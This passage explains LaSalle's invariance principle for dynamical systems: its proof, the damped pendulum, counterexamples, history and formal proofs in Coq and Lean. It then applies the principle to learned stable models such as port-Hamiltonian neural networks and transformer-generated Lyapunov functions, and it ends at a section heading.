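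dV/dt is zero whenever the pendulum is still, including at the end of every swing. The direct method therefore shows that the hanging position is stable, but not that the pendulum converges to it. The stronger condition dV/dt ≤ −αV fails at every turning point for any α > 0, so a projection layer that enforces it with this V would change the true dynamics there.

However, the pendulum doesn't stay at a turning point, because gravity sets it moving again. If it starts from rest at an angle θ₀, then after a short time τ its speed is about |sin θ₀|τ, and its energy has fallen by about (c/3) sin²θ₀ τ³. LaSalle's invariance principle generalizes this argument. It allows V to stop falling at some states, as long as one can work out which trajectories stay among those states forever.

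### The statement

Take a system dx/dt = f(x) and suppose that

- f is locally Lipschitz, so that each state has exactly one trajectory through it, and the trajectory depends continuously on the starting state;
- K is a compact (closed and bounded) set that no trajectory leaves after starting inside it;
- V is continuously differentiable on K;
- dV/dt = ∇V·f is never positive on K.

Let E be the set of states in K where dV/dt = 0, and let M be the largest invariant set inside E. Then every trajectory that starts in K approaches M, meaning that its distance from M tends to zero.

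V doesn't have to be positive, because K already keeps the trajectories bounded. The system doesn't need an equilibrium either. LaSalle's 1960 theorem assumed one at the origin, but Cohen and Rouhling (2017) point out in *A Formal Proof in Coq of LaSalle's Invariance Principle* that the proof never uses that assumption. They also note that V only has to be differentiable, and that f can be any vector field whose solutions on K exist, are unique and depend continuously on the starting state.

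M is invariant both forward and backward in time, so it consists of the states whose entire trajectory lies in E. The condition on the past can make M much smaller. For example, take dx/dt = −x on K = [−2, 2], and let V be zero for |x| ≤ 1 and (|x| − 1)² elsewhere. V decreases only where |x| > 1, so E is the interval [−1, 1]. No trajectory leaves this interval forward in time, but backward in time every state except zero grows until it leaves E. M is therefore just the origin, and the principle proves convergence to it even though V is flat around it.

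The strength of the conclusion depends on V. A constant V satisfies every hypothesis, but then E is all of K. LaSalle (1966), in *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability*, notes that two functions can be better than one. If neither V₁ nor V₂ ever increases along trajectories, the derivative of V₁ + V₂ is zero only where both derivatives are zero, so the set E for the sum is contained in the sets for V₁ and V₂.

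### Limit sets and the proof

The proof uses the limit set Γ of a trajectory x(t) to describe where the trajectory ends up. Γ is the set of all limit points of the trajectory, where a state p is a limit point if there are times t₁, t₂, … tending to infinity for which x(tₙ) converges to p. If the trajectory converges to an equilibrium, Γ is that single state, and if it winds onto a closed orbit, Γ is the whole orbit. LaSalle takes the concept from George Birkhoff.

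*Information Geometry of Gradient Flows* (Yoshizawa, 2026) gives the following compact version of the proof for a trajectory that starts in K.

1. Γ is not empty, and the trajectory approaches it. Any sequence of states in a compact set has a convergent subsequence, so limit points exist. If the trajectory did not approach Γ, it would be at least some distance ε from Γ at arbitrarily late times. The states at those times would have a limit point of their own, at least ε away from Γ, which contradicts the definition of Γ.
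2. Γ is invariant. Let p be the limit of x(tₙ), and follow the trajectory from p for a time s. Because trajectories depend continuously on their starting state, the state it reaches is the limit of x(tₙ + s). The times tₙ + s also tend to infinity, so this state is in Γ too. The argument works for negative s as well.
3. V is constant on Γ. V(x(t)) never rises, and it is bounded below because V is continuous on a compact set. It therefore tends to some value v. At any limit point p, continuity gives V(p) = lim V(x(tₙ)) = v.
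4. dV/dt is zero on Γ. By step 2, a trajectory that starts in Γ stays in Γ, where V always equals v by step 3. The derivative of a constant is zero.

So Γ is an invariant set inside E, and M contains every such set. Since the trajectory approaches Γ, it also approaches M.

Γ is also connected. If it consisted of two separate pieces, the trajectory would cross the gap between them infinitely often. The states where it crossed would then have a limit point in the gap. That point would belong to Γ, but the gap contains no points of Γ.

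### The pendulum's resting positions

To apply the principle to the pendulum, we need a region K. The set V ≤ h is unbounded because the energy repeats with every full turn of the angle, but for h < 2 it splits into separate pieces, one around each hanging position. Let K be the piece with |θ| < π. The pendulum cannot leave K for another piece, because it would have to pass through the upright position, where V is at least 2, and V never rises. For h = 1, K contains angles up to 90° and speeds up to √2.

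On K, the derivative −cω² is zero exactly where ω = 0. A trajectory that stays at ω = 0 has zero acceleration, so sin θ = 0, and the only such angle in K is θ = 0. M therefore contains only the hanging equilibrium, and every trajectory in K converges to it. Letting h approach 2 extends the result to every state with V < 2 and |θ| < π, which includes a pendulum released from rest at any angle except upright.

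The same reasoning works for the damped spring in the first section, so its ordinary energy is enough to prove convergence.

A pendulum with more energy can go over the top. To include these motions, we describe the position by (cos θ, sin θ) instead of θ, so that angles a full turn apart count as the same position. The set V ≤ h is then compact for every h. If h ≥ 2, it includes the upright equilibrium, so M consists of two states, hanging at rest and upright at rest. The limit set of each motion is connected and lies inside M, so it is a single state, and every motion of the damped pendulum converges to one of these two equilibria.

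The principle doesn't distinguish between the hanging and upright equilibria, but we can do so by comparing energies. A pendulum at rest at a small angle δ from upright has V = 1 + cos δ, which is less than the upright value of 2, so it ends up hanging. The upright position is therefore unstable. Its linearisation has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, and apart from the equilibrium itself, only two trajectories converge to it, one from each side.

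### What fails without each hypothesis

Each row of this table drops one hypothesis and keeps the others.

| Missing hypothesis | System and region | V | M | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K is bounded | dx/dt = 1 on the whole line | e^(−x) | empty | x goes to infinity |
| No trajectory leaves K | dx/dt = x on [−1, 1] | −x² | the origin | every state except 0 leaves K |
| dV/dt is never positive | dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ on the unit disc | x₁ | the origin | the state circles forever |
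| V is differentiable | the same rotation on the unit circle | minus the angle, from 0 to 2π | empty | the state circles forever |

In the last row, V falls at a constant rate except at one point of the circle, where it jumps back up by 2π.

The principle can fail when f is discontinuous, even if solutions exist and are unique. On the unit square, let dx/dt = −x, with dy/dt = 0 where x > 0 and dy/dt = −y where x = 0. For V = x² + y², the derivative is −2x² where x > 0 and −2y² where x = 0, so M is the origin. But the trajectory from (1, 1) is (e^(−t), 1), which converges to (0, 1). Solutions do not depend continuously on the starting state, since y stays at 1 if x starts slightly above zero but decays if x starts at zero. Step 2 of the proof fails because the trajectory that starts at the limit point (0, 1) moves away from it. As an earlier section showed, a projection layer can produce such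 jumps in f at the target if the nominal velocity there is not zero.

Unbounded trajectories are the most common difficulty in practice. In a talk in October 1964, printed as *Applications of Liapunov Stability Theory to Control Systems*, LaSalle gave a version for an arbitrary region G. If a trajectory remains in G, where dV/dt never changes sign, it approaches M together with infinity. When M is bounded, it either approaches M or goes to infinity. One of the talk's examples is a damped spring with a quadratic term. With all its constants set to 1, it reads

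d²x/dt² + dx/dt + x + x² = 0.

For y = dx/dt, the energy V = ½y² + ½x² + ⅓x³ has derivative −y², so it cannot rise. The system has a stable equilibrium at x = 0 and a saddle at x = −1, where V = 1/6. Let G be the states to the left of the saddle with V < 1/6. No trajectory can leave G, because it would have to cross the line x = −1, where V is at least 1/6. M contains only the saddle, which is on the boundary of G, but no trajectory in G can converge to it, because V starts below 1/6. Instead, they all go to infinity in finite time. One example is the trajectory that starts at rest at x = −2, where V = −2/3.

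The principle also requires that f does not depend on time. LaSalle's counterexample is a spring whose friction grows exponentially:

d²x/dt² + (2 + e^t) dx/dt + x = 0.

The spring x″ + (2 + e^t)x′ + x = 0 has energy ½(x² + y²), where y = x′, and the derivative of this energy is −(2 + e^t)y². If the friction were constant, a derivative of this form would imply convergence to zero. But x = 1 + e^(−t) is a solution, and it converges to 1, because the growing friction holds the spring in a stretched position that is not an equilibrium. LaSalle shows that every solution converges to zero if the friction stays between two positive constants.

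A version of the principle also holds when f is periodic in time. Consider a spring with stiffness a + cos t, where a > 1, and friction coefficient k. LaSalle uses V = ½(x² + y²/(a + cos t)), where x is the displacement and y is the velocity. The derivative of V is never positive if 2k√(a² − 1) > 1. For a = 2, any friction coefficient above 0.29 makes the spring settle.

### Attraction without stability

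Stability of a set M is defined as for an equilibrium, with distances measured to M. LaSalle's principle proves only attraction, which does not imply stability. For example, the set of the pendulum's two resting positions attracts every trajectory, but it is not stable, because the pendulum can start arbitrarily close to upright and still fall, moving far from both positions on the way down.

The set is not stable here because V has different values on it, 0 at the bottom and 2 at the top. The usual extra condition is that V is zero on M and positive everywhere else. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, prove that M is then stable if V is continuous, never rises along trajectories, and has a compact sublevel set V ≤ δ₀ for some δ₀ > 0. No trajectory leaves any of the smaller sublevel sets, and these shrink to M as the level falls to zero. Their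 proof does not need the motion to be continuous, so it also covers systems whose state can jump.

LaSalle gives a weaker condition for stability, which does not require V to be positive. Suppose that M lies inside a bounded region V < η where V never increases along trajectories. If V has the same value v everywhere on the boundary of M, then M is stable. A trajectory that starts outside M cannot enter it, because M is also invariant backwards in time, so the trajectory's limit points lie on the boundary, where V = v. Since V never increases, it must have started at v or higher. V is therefore at least v outside M, which LaSalle shows is enough for M to be stable.

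If M is a single state, V takes only one value on it. Attraction then implies stability, so the pendulum argument on the smaller region proves asymptotic stability.

This is consistent with the existence of equilibria that attract every trajectory but are not stable. On a circle with dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ, the only equilibrium is θ = 0. Every trajectory converges to it, but one that starts just ahead of it first goes all the way around the circle, so the equilibrium is not stable. The principle can't single out this equilibrium. A continuous V that never rises along trajectories must be constant here, because V tends to the same value at both ends of each trajectory, and M is then the whole circle.

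### Rates and single limits

The principle gives no rate of convergence. The damped pendulum shows why one cannot expect a uniform rate on K. With c = 0.5, a small deviation from the upright position grows roughly like e^(0.78t). Starting at rest ten times closer to upright delays the fall by about 2.9 time units, and the delay grows without bound as the starting position approaches upright. Near the bottom the pendulum does converge exponentially, but this follows from the linearisation there.

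A trajectory can also approach M without converging to any one state in it. In polar coordinates, take the system

dr/dt = −(r − 1)³, dφ/dt = r − 1

on the ring ½ ≤ r ≤ 2. With V = (r − 1)², the derivative is −2(r − 1)⁴, so M is the circle r = 1. Every state on this circle is an equilibrium. V is zero on the circle and positive elsewhere, so M is stable as well as attractive. From r = 2 and φ = 0, the solution is

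r = 1 + 1/√(1 + 2t), φ = √(1 + 2t) − 1.

The radius converges to 1, but the angle grows without bound. The state has made about seven turns by t = 1,000 and 71 by t = 100,000. It moves more and more slowly past equilibria and never settles at one.

Yoshizawa discusses this gap for gradient flows, dx/dt = −∇J(x), where V = J has derivative −|∇J|². M is then the set of critical points of J, all of which are equilibria. If J is real-analytic (locally equal to its Taylor series), an inequality by the Polish mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz rules out endless wandering. Shift J so that it tends to zero along the trajectory. Near a limit point,

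|∇J| ≥ k|J|^q

for some constants k > 0 and 0 < q < 1. As long as J is positive, J^(1−q) falls at the rate

(1 − q)J^(−q)|∇J|² ≥ (1 − q)k|∇J|.

The speed of the trajectory is |∇J|, so integrating over time bounds the length of the remaining path by J^(1−q)/((1 − q)k). A path of finite length converges to a single state. For the learned energies in the previous section, any bounded trajectory therefore converges to one equilibrium if the network uses an analytic activation such as tanh. The ring system is also analytic, but the argument does not apply to it because it is not a gradient flow.

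### History

Evgenii Barbashin and Nikolai Krasovskii published a special case of the principle, for global convergence to an equilibrium, in the Soviet Union in 1952. Krasovskii published the general result in a book in 1959. The American mathematician Joseph LaSalle found it independently and published it in 1960, and many authors now name it after all three.

In the 1964 talk, LaSalle argued that two theorems contain all the major results of Lyapunov type for time-independent systems: Lyapunov's original stability theorem and the result on limit sets, which LaSalle described as "based on ideas of my own". LaSalle also derived several theorems about instability and unbounded trajectories from the limit set result. The name "invariance principle" comes from the 1966 report, which explains that conclusions about a trajectory become sharper whenever its limit set is known to be invariant.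 The report also cites Krasovskii's book, but for its work on equations with delays. It credits Taro Yoshizawa's work on time-dependent systems and Jack Hale's on delays with bringing LaSalle back to the subject.

### Machine-checked proofs

Cohen and Rouhling checked the principle in the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq), which verifies every step of a proof against a small set of logical rules. Their code is about 1,250 lines long, but only about 250 lines concern limit sets and the principle itself. Most of the rest builds up the topology, such as convergence to a set and properties of compact sets.

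Their theorem has a slightly stronger conclusion than LaSalle's. It uses the union of the limit sets of all trajectories that start in K, instead of the largest invariant set in E. The difference matters because they define invariance only forward in time. In the earlier example with dx/dt = −x and a V that is flat on [−1, 1], the largest invariant set in this sense is the whole interval, while the union of the limit sets contains only the origin.

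Cohen and Rouhling assumed that solutions exist, are unique and depend continuously on the starting state, because no suitable library of results on differential equations was available. Rouhling later applied the theorem to a controller that swings up an inverted pendulum, in *A Formal Proof in Coq of a Control Function for the Inverted Pendulum* (2018).

Doll and Shames have since proved the principle in another proof assistant, Lean, for both points and sets. Lean's mathematical library still lacks a theorem that solutions exist for all time, so they cannot yet fully prove that an equilibrium of a differential equation is stable. They also warn that Lean checks proofs but not whether the definitions express what their author intended.

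In *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*, Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026) proved the missing facts about differential equations in Rocq. If the field is locally Lipschitz and the solutions remain in a compact set, then solutions exist and are unique for all future time. Two solutions that start a distance d apart are at most d·e^(kt) apart after time t, where k is a Lipschitz constant of the field. These results let them apply Cohen and Rouhling's theorem to a specific system without assuming anything about its solutions.

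The system describes the error of an algorithm that estimates which way is up for a humanoid robot. Like the pendulum, it has two equilibria, one where the estimate is correct and one where it is exactly upside down. A quadratic Lyapunov function never increases, and its derivative is zero only at these two states. Affeldt and colleagues use the connectedness of the limit set to prove that every error converges to one of the two equilibria. They have not yet formalised the result that almost every starting error converges to the equilibrium where the estimate is correct.

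## Checking LaSalle's condition for learned models

Suppose that V is zero at the target, is positive elsewhere and grows without bound, and that dV/dt is never positive. By LaSalle's principle, every trajectory then approaches M, the largest invariant set among the states where dV/dt = 0. To prove that every trajectory converges to the target, we must still show that M contains only the target. This was easy for the pendulum, because dV/dt was zero exactly where the velocity was zero. In general, the states where dV/dt = 0 form a curved set with no explicit formula, and finding the trajectories that stay inside it can look as hard as solving the equation.

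### Differentiating again

*Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions* (Liu and Fitzsimmons, 2025) uses a test that needs only derivatives. Let V⁽¹⁾ = dV/dt, and let V⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = ∇V⁽ᵏ⁾·f be the rate of change of V⁽ᵏ⁾ along trajectories. If a trajectory stays where V⁽¹⁾ = 0, all the later derivatives are also zero along it. So M contains only the target if, for some fixed r, at least one of V⁽¹⁾, …, V⁽ʳ⁾ is nonzero at each state except the target.

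Their example is

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁³ − x₂³, with V = x₁⁴ + 2x₂².

The first derivative is 4x₁³x₂ + 4x₂(−x₁³ − x₂³) = −4x₂⁴, which is zero on the whole x₁-axis. The second is 16x₂³(x₁³ + x₂³), which is zero there too. Each further differentiation removes at most one factor of x₂, so V⁽³⁾ and V⁽⁴⁾ also vanish on the axis. To find V⁽⁵⁾, start at a state (x₁, 0). After a short time τ, x₂ is about −x₁³τ, so V⁽¹⁾ is about −4x₁¹²τ⁴. Differentiating four times in τ gives

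V⁽⁵⁾ = −96x₁¹² on the axis.

This is zero only at the origin, so the origin is globally asymptotically stable. A quadratic V could not have proved this. Near the origin the system is approximately dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = 0, as in Jongeneel's counterexample, and by the same argument any V with a positive definite Hessian increases somewhere nearby.

The second derivative never helps in checking LaSalle's condition, because V⁽¹⁾ is at its maximum wherever it is zero, so its gradient is zero there and V⁽²⁾ is too. In general, the first nonzero derivative at a state has odd order, because an even order would make V⁽¹⁾ positive just before or just after the trajectory passes through that state.

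For polynomial systems with a polynomial V, the test is exact. If all the derivatives are zero at some state, V⁽¹⁾ has a zero Taylor series in time along the trajectory through that state, so the trajectory never leaves the set where V⁽¹⁾ = 0 and the state belongs to M. Liu and Fitzsimmons also point to an algebraic result that some finite r always suffices, though the result doesn't give r in advance.

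This test needs more care when V is a neural network. The smoothed ReLU in Manek and Kolter's V has only one continuous derivative, so V⁽²⁾ is undefined at some states. The test can also fail even when LaSalle's principle proves convergence to the origin. In the previous section's example, with dx/dt = −x and a V that is flat on [−1, 1], every derivative is zero inside the interval, but M contains only the origin. Analytic activations such as tanh and softplus avoid both problems.

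### Automating the test

Liu and Fitzsimmons use Z3, a solver that decides logical formulas about polynomials in exact arithmetic. They choose which terms V may contain and have Z3 look for coefficients that make V positive and V⁽¹⁾ non-positive at every nonzero state. They also require V⁽ʳ⁾ ≠ 0 wherever V⁽¹⁾ = 0 away from the origin, and try increasing values of r in a loop. Finding V first and testing it afterwards probably takes less computation, but the search may then return a V that fails the test when another would have passed.

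Z3 becomes slow with more than about three unknown coefficients, so they first remove some by algebra. Take V = ax₁⁴ + bx₂² in the example above. Its derivative is

(4a − 2b)x₁³x₂ − 2bx₂⁴.

For a fixed nonzero x₂, varying x₁ can make the x₁³ term arbitrarily large with either sign, so its coefficient must be zero. Hence b = 2a, and only one unknown remains.

The LaSalle condition was tested on three systems, each with dx₁/dt = x₂. The table's fourth column gives the lowest-order derivative that is nonzero on the x₁-axis, away from the origin.

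| dx₂/dt | V found | dV/dt | First nonzero derivative | Fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −x₁³ − x₂³ | x₁⁴ + 2x₂² | −4x₂⁴ | fifth, −96x₁¹² | 0.29 s |
| −x₁⁵ − 3x₂ | x₁⁶ + 3x₂² | −18x₂² | third, −36x₁¹⁰ | 0.10 s |
| −x₁ − 7x₂⁵ | x₁² + x₂² | −14x₂⁶ | seventh, −10,080x₁⁶ | 0.61 s |

Three search methods solved all three systems in under two seconds each, and the same methods without the LaSalle condition solved none. However, these systems are small and polynomial. A tanh network is not a polynomial, and for a neural network, V⁽⁵⁾ involves fifth derivatives of V and fourth derivatives of f.

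### Why sampling and small errors cause trouble

Numerical methods struggle here because a small error in satisfying b = 2a can be hard to detect. Suppose training nearly finds the right V but leaves 4a − 2b = 0.001, with b close to 2. At x₁ = 1, the derivative is then about 0.001x₂ − 4x₂⁴, which is positive for x₂ between 0 and 0.063 but never exceeds 0.00003. A test on sampled states could easily miss this violation or treat it as rounding error.

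The same thing happens with any learned V. If its gradient differs from that of a valid V by e(x), its derivative along trajectories differs by e(x)·f(x). A small error does no harm where the valid derivative is −1, but it alone determines the sign where the valid derivative is zero. The states where it is zero usually form a curve or surface with no volume, so random samples almost never land on them.

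More samples don't solve the problem. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove this for the system

dx₁/dt = −x₁³ + x₁⁵x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂³ − x₁⁶,

whose only quadratic Lyapunov functions are the multiples of x₁² + x₂². For any finite set of samples, there is a quadratic with two slightly different coefficients that passes at every sample and is still invalid. Finding a counterexample, adding it to the samples and refitting leads to the same situation again. They also trained polynomial networks by gradient descent, with worse results than linear programming and the same weakness. Rounding the coefficients sometimes recovers the exact function, but they regard that as ad hoc.

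SOSTOOLS, a standard sum-of-squares program, came very close on the third system in the table. It returned

0.7248x₁² − 8.155 × 10⁻¹¹x₁x₂ + 0.7248x₂².

This function isn't a Lyapunov function because its derivative on the x₁-axis is +8.155 × 10⁻¹¹x₁². Deleting the middle term makes it one.

### Port-Hamiltonian networks

A learned model can avoid these sign errors if its equations make dV/dt non-positive for any weights. Port-Hamiltonian networks do this with the form

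dx/dt = (J(x) − R(x))∇H(x).

H is a network for the energy. The matrix J is skew-symmetric (J′ = −J) and moves energy around without changing the total. The matrix R is symmetric and positive semidefinite, and represents damping. For the pendulum, J has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and R has the friction coefficient c in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. The energy changes at the rate

dH/dt = ∇H′J∇H − ∇H′R∇H = −∇H′R∇H ≤ 0,

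because ∇H′J∇H equals its own negative and is therefore zero.

Roth, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, build H from an input-convex network g:

H(x) = g(x) − g(x*) − ∇g(x*)·(x − x*) + ε|x − x*|².

Subtracting the tangent plane at x* puts the minimum at x*, which can be fixed or learned. Other networks output the entries of J and of a triangular matrix L, and R is computed as LL′.

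The derivative of H is zero exactly where R∇H = 0. If R is positive definite, this happens only at the target, and the direct method finishes the proof. A lower bound on R also gives a rate. *Learning Stable and Passive Neural Differential Equations* uses a PLNet as H and requires R ⪰ εI (no eigenvalue of R is below ε). The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, with the PLNet's constant μ, then gives

dH/dt ≤ −ε|∇H|² ≤ −2εμ²(H − min H),

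so the distance to the target shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of e^(−εμ²t).

A positive definite R rules out the pendulum because it would add damping to the equation dθ/dt = ω, which has none. When R is only semidefinite, the theorem of Roth and colleagues gives stability and bounded trajectories but not convergence. They argue that a failure to converge is unlikely unless R vanishes in a large region, because such a trajectory must eventually have R∇H = 0 at all later times. Two separate springs with friction on only one of them show that this argument is wrong. The damped spring never comes completely to rest in finite time, so R∇H keeps taking nonzero values, and R itself is never zero, yet the other spring oscillates forever. To prove convergence, one has to rule out motions that the damping never affects, and the size of the region where R vanishes is not enough to do that.

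Heilig, Püttschneider and colleagues (2026), in *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Systems with Multiple Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, do this for mechanical systems. They write H = T(p) + U(q), where p is the momentum, q the position, T the kinetic energy and U the potential energy:

dq/dt = ∇T(p), dp/dt = −∇U(q) − D(x)∇T(p).

The extra assumption is that the friction matrix D is positive definite, so friction acts on every momentum. The energy derivative is −∇T′D∇T, which is zero only when p = 0 because T is convex with its only minimum there. As with the pendulum, a trajectory can stay at p = 0 only at an equilibrium, where ∇U(q) = 0, so M consists of the equilibria. If U has a single critical point, every motion converges to it.

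Heilig and colleagues want several resting positions, so they make U a product of convex functions, each zero at one of them. Between two of these minima of U there must be at least one other equilibrium. They assume that there are finitely many of these other equilibria, and that each is hyperbolic and has an unstable direction. The states that converge to them then have zero total volume, and every other trajectory settles at one of the chosen positions.

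The product form doesn't guarantee that assumption. Let B(q) = (q + 1)² + (q + 1)⁸, which is convex with its minimum at −1, and let U(q) = B(q)B(−q). U has the intended minima at ±1 but also a false one at q = 0, where U = 4 and its second derivative is 32. A mass released from rest near zero would settle there. Heilig and colleagues checked their trained models by searching for critical points from a grid of starting states. They found no false minima in ten training runs on each of three systems. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

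Two of those systems are Duffing oscillators, in which a particle with friction moves in a potential with two wells. The third is a pendulum over four magnets. The table gives the mean error in the predicted velocities on test data.

| Model | Duffing | Asymmetric Duffing | Four magnets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 0.0039 | 0.0065 | 0.0152 |
| Single-minimum energy (Roth and colleagues) | 0.0883 | 0.0640 | 0.0842 |
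| Product energy (Heilig and colleagues) | 0.0009 | 0.0034 | 0.0248 |

The product model also reached the unconstrained network's final training loss in 8.5, 2.7 and 1.8 times fewer steps. But it started with considerable prior information, since the user supplied the number of resting positions and training began from their true locations plus some noise. *Structure- and Stability-Preserving Learning of Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nghiem, 2026) also drops the convexity requirement and builds known stable equilibria into training.

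When the real system does have a single resting state, the convex version works well on little data. Roth and colleagues modelled the heating of meat in an oven from two simulated runs of 280 samples each. Adding hidden state variables tended to improve the stable model's predictions on 15 test runs, while the unconstrained models tended to get worse and often became unstable. In a model of metal 3D printing with 40 state variables, they trained on two runs and evaluated on 25, including those two. The stable model's temperature error peaked below 30 kelvin and then declined, while the unconstrained models' errors grew rapidly.

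They also used measurements from a pair of water tanks, where the pump voltage is an input and the stability theorem applies once the pump is off. When the resting level was left free, it ranged from −0.196 to 0.432 volts on the sensor's scale across 20 trained models. The correct value is zero, assuming perfect calibration. The theorem therefore guaranteed that every model would settle, but the models did not settle at exactly the right level.

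### Negative imaginary neural differential equations

*Negative Imaginary Neural ODEs* (Shi, Wang and Manchester, 2025) learns a controller for a mechanical system instead of a model of it. The sensors measure positions, and the motors apply forces at the same places. A system is negative imaginary if its stored energy grows no faster than u·dy/dt, where u is the input and y the output. When u is a force and y a position, u·dy/dt is the power supplied. The name comes from the linear theory, which states the property in terms of the imaginary part of the frequency response.

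The controller has its own state z and energy H₂. It receives the position q and returns the force C(z):

dz/dt = (J − R)e, with e = ∇H₂(z) − (∂C/∂z)′q.

R is positive definite. If H₁ is the energy of the mechanical system, the Lyapunov candidate for the two together is

W = H₁ + H₂(z) − q·C(z), with dW/dt = −v′Dv − e′Re,

where v is the velocity and D the friction matrix. D can be zero, so the controller may have to supply all the damping.

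For dW/dt to stay at zero, e must stay at zero, so dz/dt = 0 and the controller's state z is constant. Shi and colleagues take C from a bi-Lipschitz network, so ∂C/∂z has full rank, and with z constant and e = 0, q must then be constant too. The whole system is therefore at an equilibrium, where the controller's force balances the spring force, so C(z) = ∇U(q).

The last step is to exclude every equilibrium except the origin. Let η measure the stiffness of the mechanical system, with U ≥ ½η|q|² and |∇U| ≥ η|q|. Let γ be the lower Lipschitz constant of the network whose squared norm gives H₂, and μ the upper Lipschitz constant of C. At an equilibrium,

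η|q| ≤ |C(z)| ≤ μ|z| and γ²|z| ≤ |∇H₂(z)| ≤ μ|q|.

Multiplying these gives ηγ² ≤ μ² unless q and z are both zero. So the extra assumption is μ < √η γ, which also makes W positive away from the origin.

A frictionless spring with unit mass and stiffness illustrates this condition. Let H₂ = ½z², C = μz, J = 0 and R = 1. Then e = z − μq and dW/dt = −e². If e is zero but the velocity v is not, e changes at the rate −μv and the state leaves the set where e = 0. If e and v are both zero, the second derivative of e is μ(1 − μ²)q. For 0 < μ < 1, this is nonzero unless q = 0, so the repeated-derivative test succeeds at order five. For μ = 1 the test fails, as it should, because the controller exactly cancels the spring whenever z = q, so every such state with v = 0 is an equilibrium.

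Shi and colleagues also let J and R depend on other sensor data, such as a camera image. If that signal depends on anything besides the state, the equations vary with time and the standard form of LaSalle's principle no longer applies. For example, if the signal made R shrink like e^(−t), R would still be positive definite at every moment, but the controller would gradually stop responding, and a frictionless plant could keep swinging forever. A fixed positive lower bound on R would exclude this case.

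Their experiment used three masses joined by nonlinear springs on a frictionless floor, initially displaced by 1, 2 and 3 metres. They trained the controller over ten simulated seconds to reduce a cost function that combined displacement, momentum and force. It brought the masses to rest at the equilibrium, while an LSTM (a standard recurrent network) trained on the same cost function only kept them close to it. They also tested a linear negative imaginary controller, which guarantees stability as the neural version does. When they scaled the starting displacements by six factors from ⅛ to 4, the neural version reached a lower cost than both alternatives every time.

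### Transformers that write Lyapunov functions

If a system's equations are known but its energy isn't, one can try to guess a formula for V. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to do this. It takes the equations as a sequence of symbols and outputs V as another. Their definition requires V to be positive away from the origin and to grow without bound, but requires only dV/dt ≤ 0, so the energy of a frictionless spring qualifies. A correct V therefore proves stability and bounded trajectories, but proving convergence also requires showing that M is the origin. Alfarano and colleagues state LaSalle's theorem and note that M is the origin in many cases, but they don't require this when counting a V as a success.

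They made most of the training data backwards, choosing V first and then a vector field for it. Each component of the field is −hᵢ²∂V/∂xᵢ plus a part perpendicular to ∇V, which gives

dV/dt = −Σ hᵢ²(∂V/∂xᵢ)².

This resembles a port-Hamiltonian system with a diagonal R. In larger systems some of the hᵢ can be zero, which leaves those directions undamped, as in the two-spring example. LaSalle's condition can then fail, so it has to be checked.

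The transformer's first guess was correct for 99% of held-out polynomial systems generated in the same way as its training data. Systems generated forwards, by solving random polynomial systems with a sum-of-squares program, were harder, and it solved 73% of them with 50 guesses. Adding 300 forward examples of a related, easier problem to a million backward training examples raised this to 83%. On a similar set of problems, the improved model scored 84%, while 25 master's students, who each had half an hour for three problems, scored 9%.

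The rates were much lower on random systems that nobody had solved. The best models found a valid function for 11.8% of polynomial systems with two or three equations and 10.1% of those with up to five, compared with 1.1% and 0.7% for the sum-of-squares program. For non-polynomial systems the rate was 12.7%. Many of these systems are presumably unstable and have no Lyapunov function, so the rates understate the method's ability by an unknown amount. Verifier timeouts also lowered the rates, because they counted as failures. With a ten-minute limit, the two verifiers timed out on 17.4% and 10.4% of functions known to be correct.

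Fu and colleagues later tested the transformer and their own method, SLyM, with the same check. The transformer solved 141 of 600 generated systems and 41 of 109 from the control literature, while SLyM solved 326 and 92. Much of the gap came from the transformer's coefficients. When they kept only its proposed terms and fitted the coefficients by optimisation, its totals rose to 263 and 59. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) objects instead that these methods search locally, whereas its own branch-and-bound method aims for a globally optimal formula.

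SLyM's acceptance check also allows dV/dt = 0, but its fitting step aims for more. It penalises sampled states where dV/dt exceeds −0.01|x|², which favours functions that don't need LaSalle's principle. For the system

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + ⅓x₁³ − x₂,

the mechanical energy has derivative −x₂², but SLyM found V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², whose derivative near the origin is −(x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂²) plus smaller terms. That margin also makes the result less sensitive to small errors in the coefficients. By default the fit ignores states within 0.3 of the origin, and for some systems it has to. In the third system of the earlier table, the linear part is a pure rotation, so no smooth V can decrease as fast as a multiple of |x|² all the way down to the target.

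## Learned dynamics that settle on a cycle, a line or a bounded region

Some systems never come to rest, such as a beating heart or the air behind a chimney on a windy day. A model that sends every trajectory to a single equilibrium will eventually get these systems wrong, even if it fits the data well at first. Naoya Takeishi and Yoshinobu Kawahara's *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* therefore replaces the equilibrium in Manek and Kolter's construction with a set S, such as a closed curve, a line or a solid region. Trajectories must approach S and stay in it, but they may keep moving inside it.

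### A Lyapunov candidate built from the distance to a set

For each state z, let p be the point of S nearest to z. Takeishi and Kawahara define

V(z) = σ(q(z) − q(p)) + ε|z − p|²,

where q is an input-convex network, and σ and ε play the same roles as in Manek and Kolter's V, which is the case of a single point. In general V is zero on S and at least ε times the squared distance elsewhere.

V has no local minima outside S, because it rises along the straight line from p to z. Every state on this segment has p as its nearest point of S, since a point of S nearer to one of those states would also be nearer to z. So q(p) is constant along the segment. The difference q − q(p) starts at zero and is convex along the segment, so once it becomes positive it keeps growing. The σ term therefore never falls, and the squared distance rises throughout. At z, V falls towards p at a rate of at least 2ε|z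 − p| per unit of distance, and wherever V is differentiable its gradient has at least that length.

Takeishi and Kawahara assume that S is convex, which excludes their main example, a circle. The argument above requires V to be differentiable, but does not require S to be convex. V may not be differentiable at a point that has two equally close nearest points in S.

### The five steps

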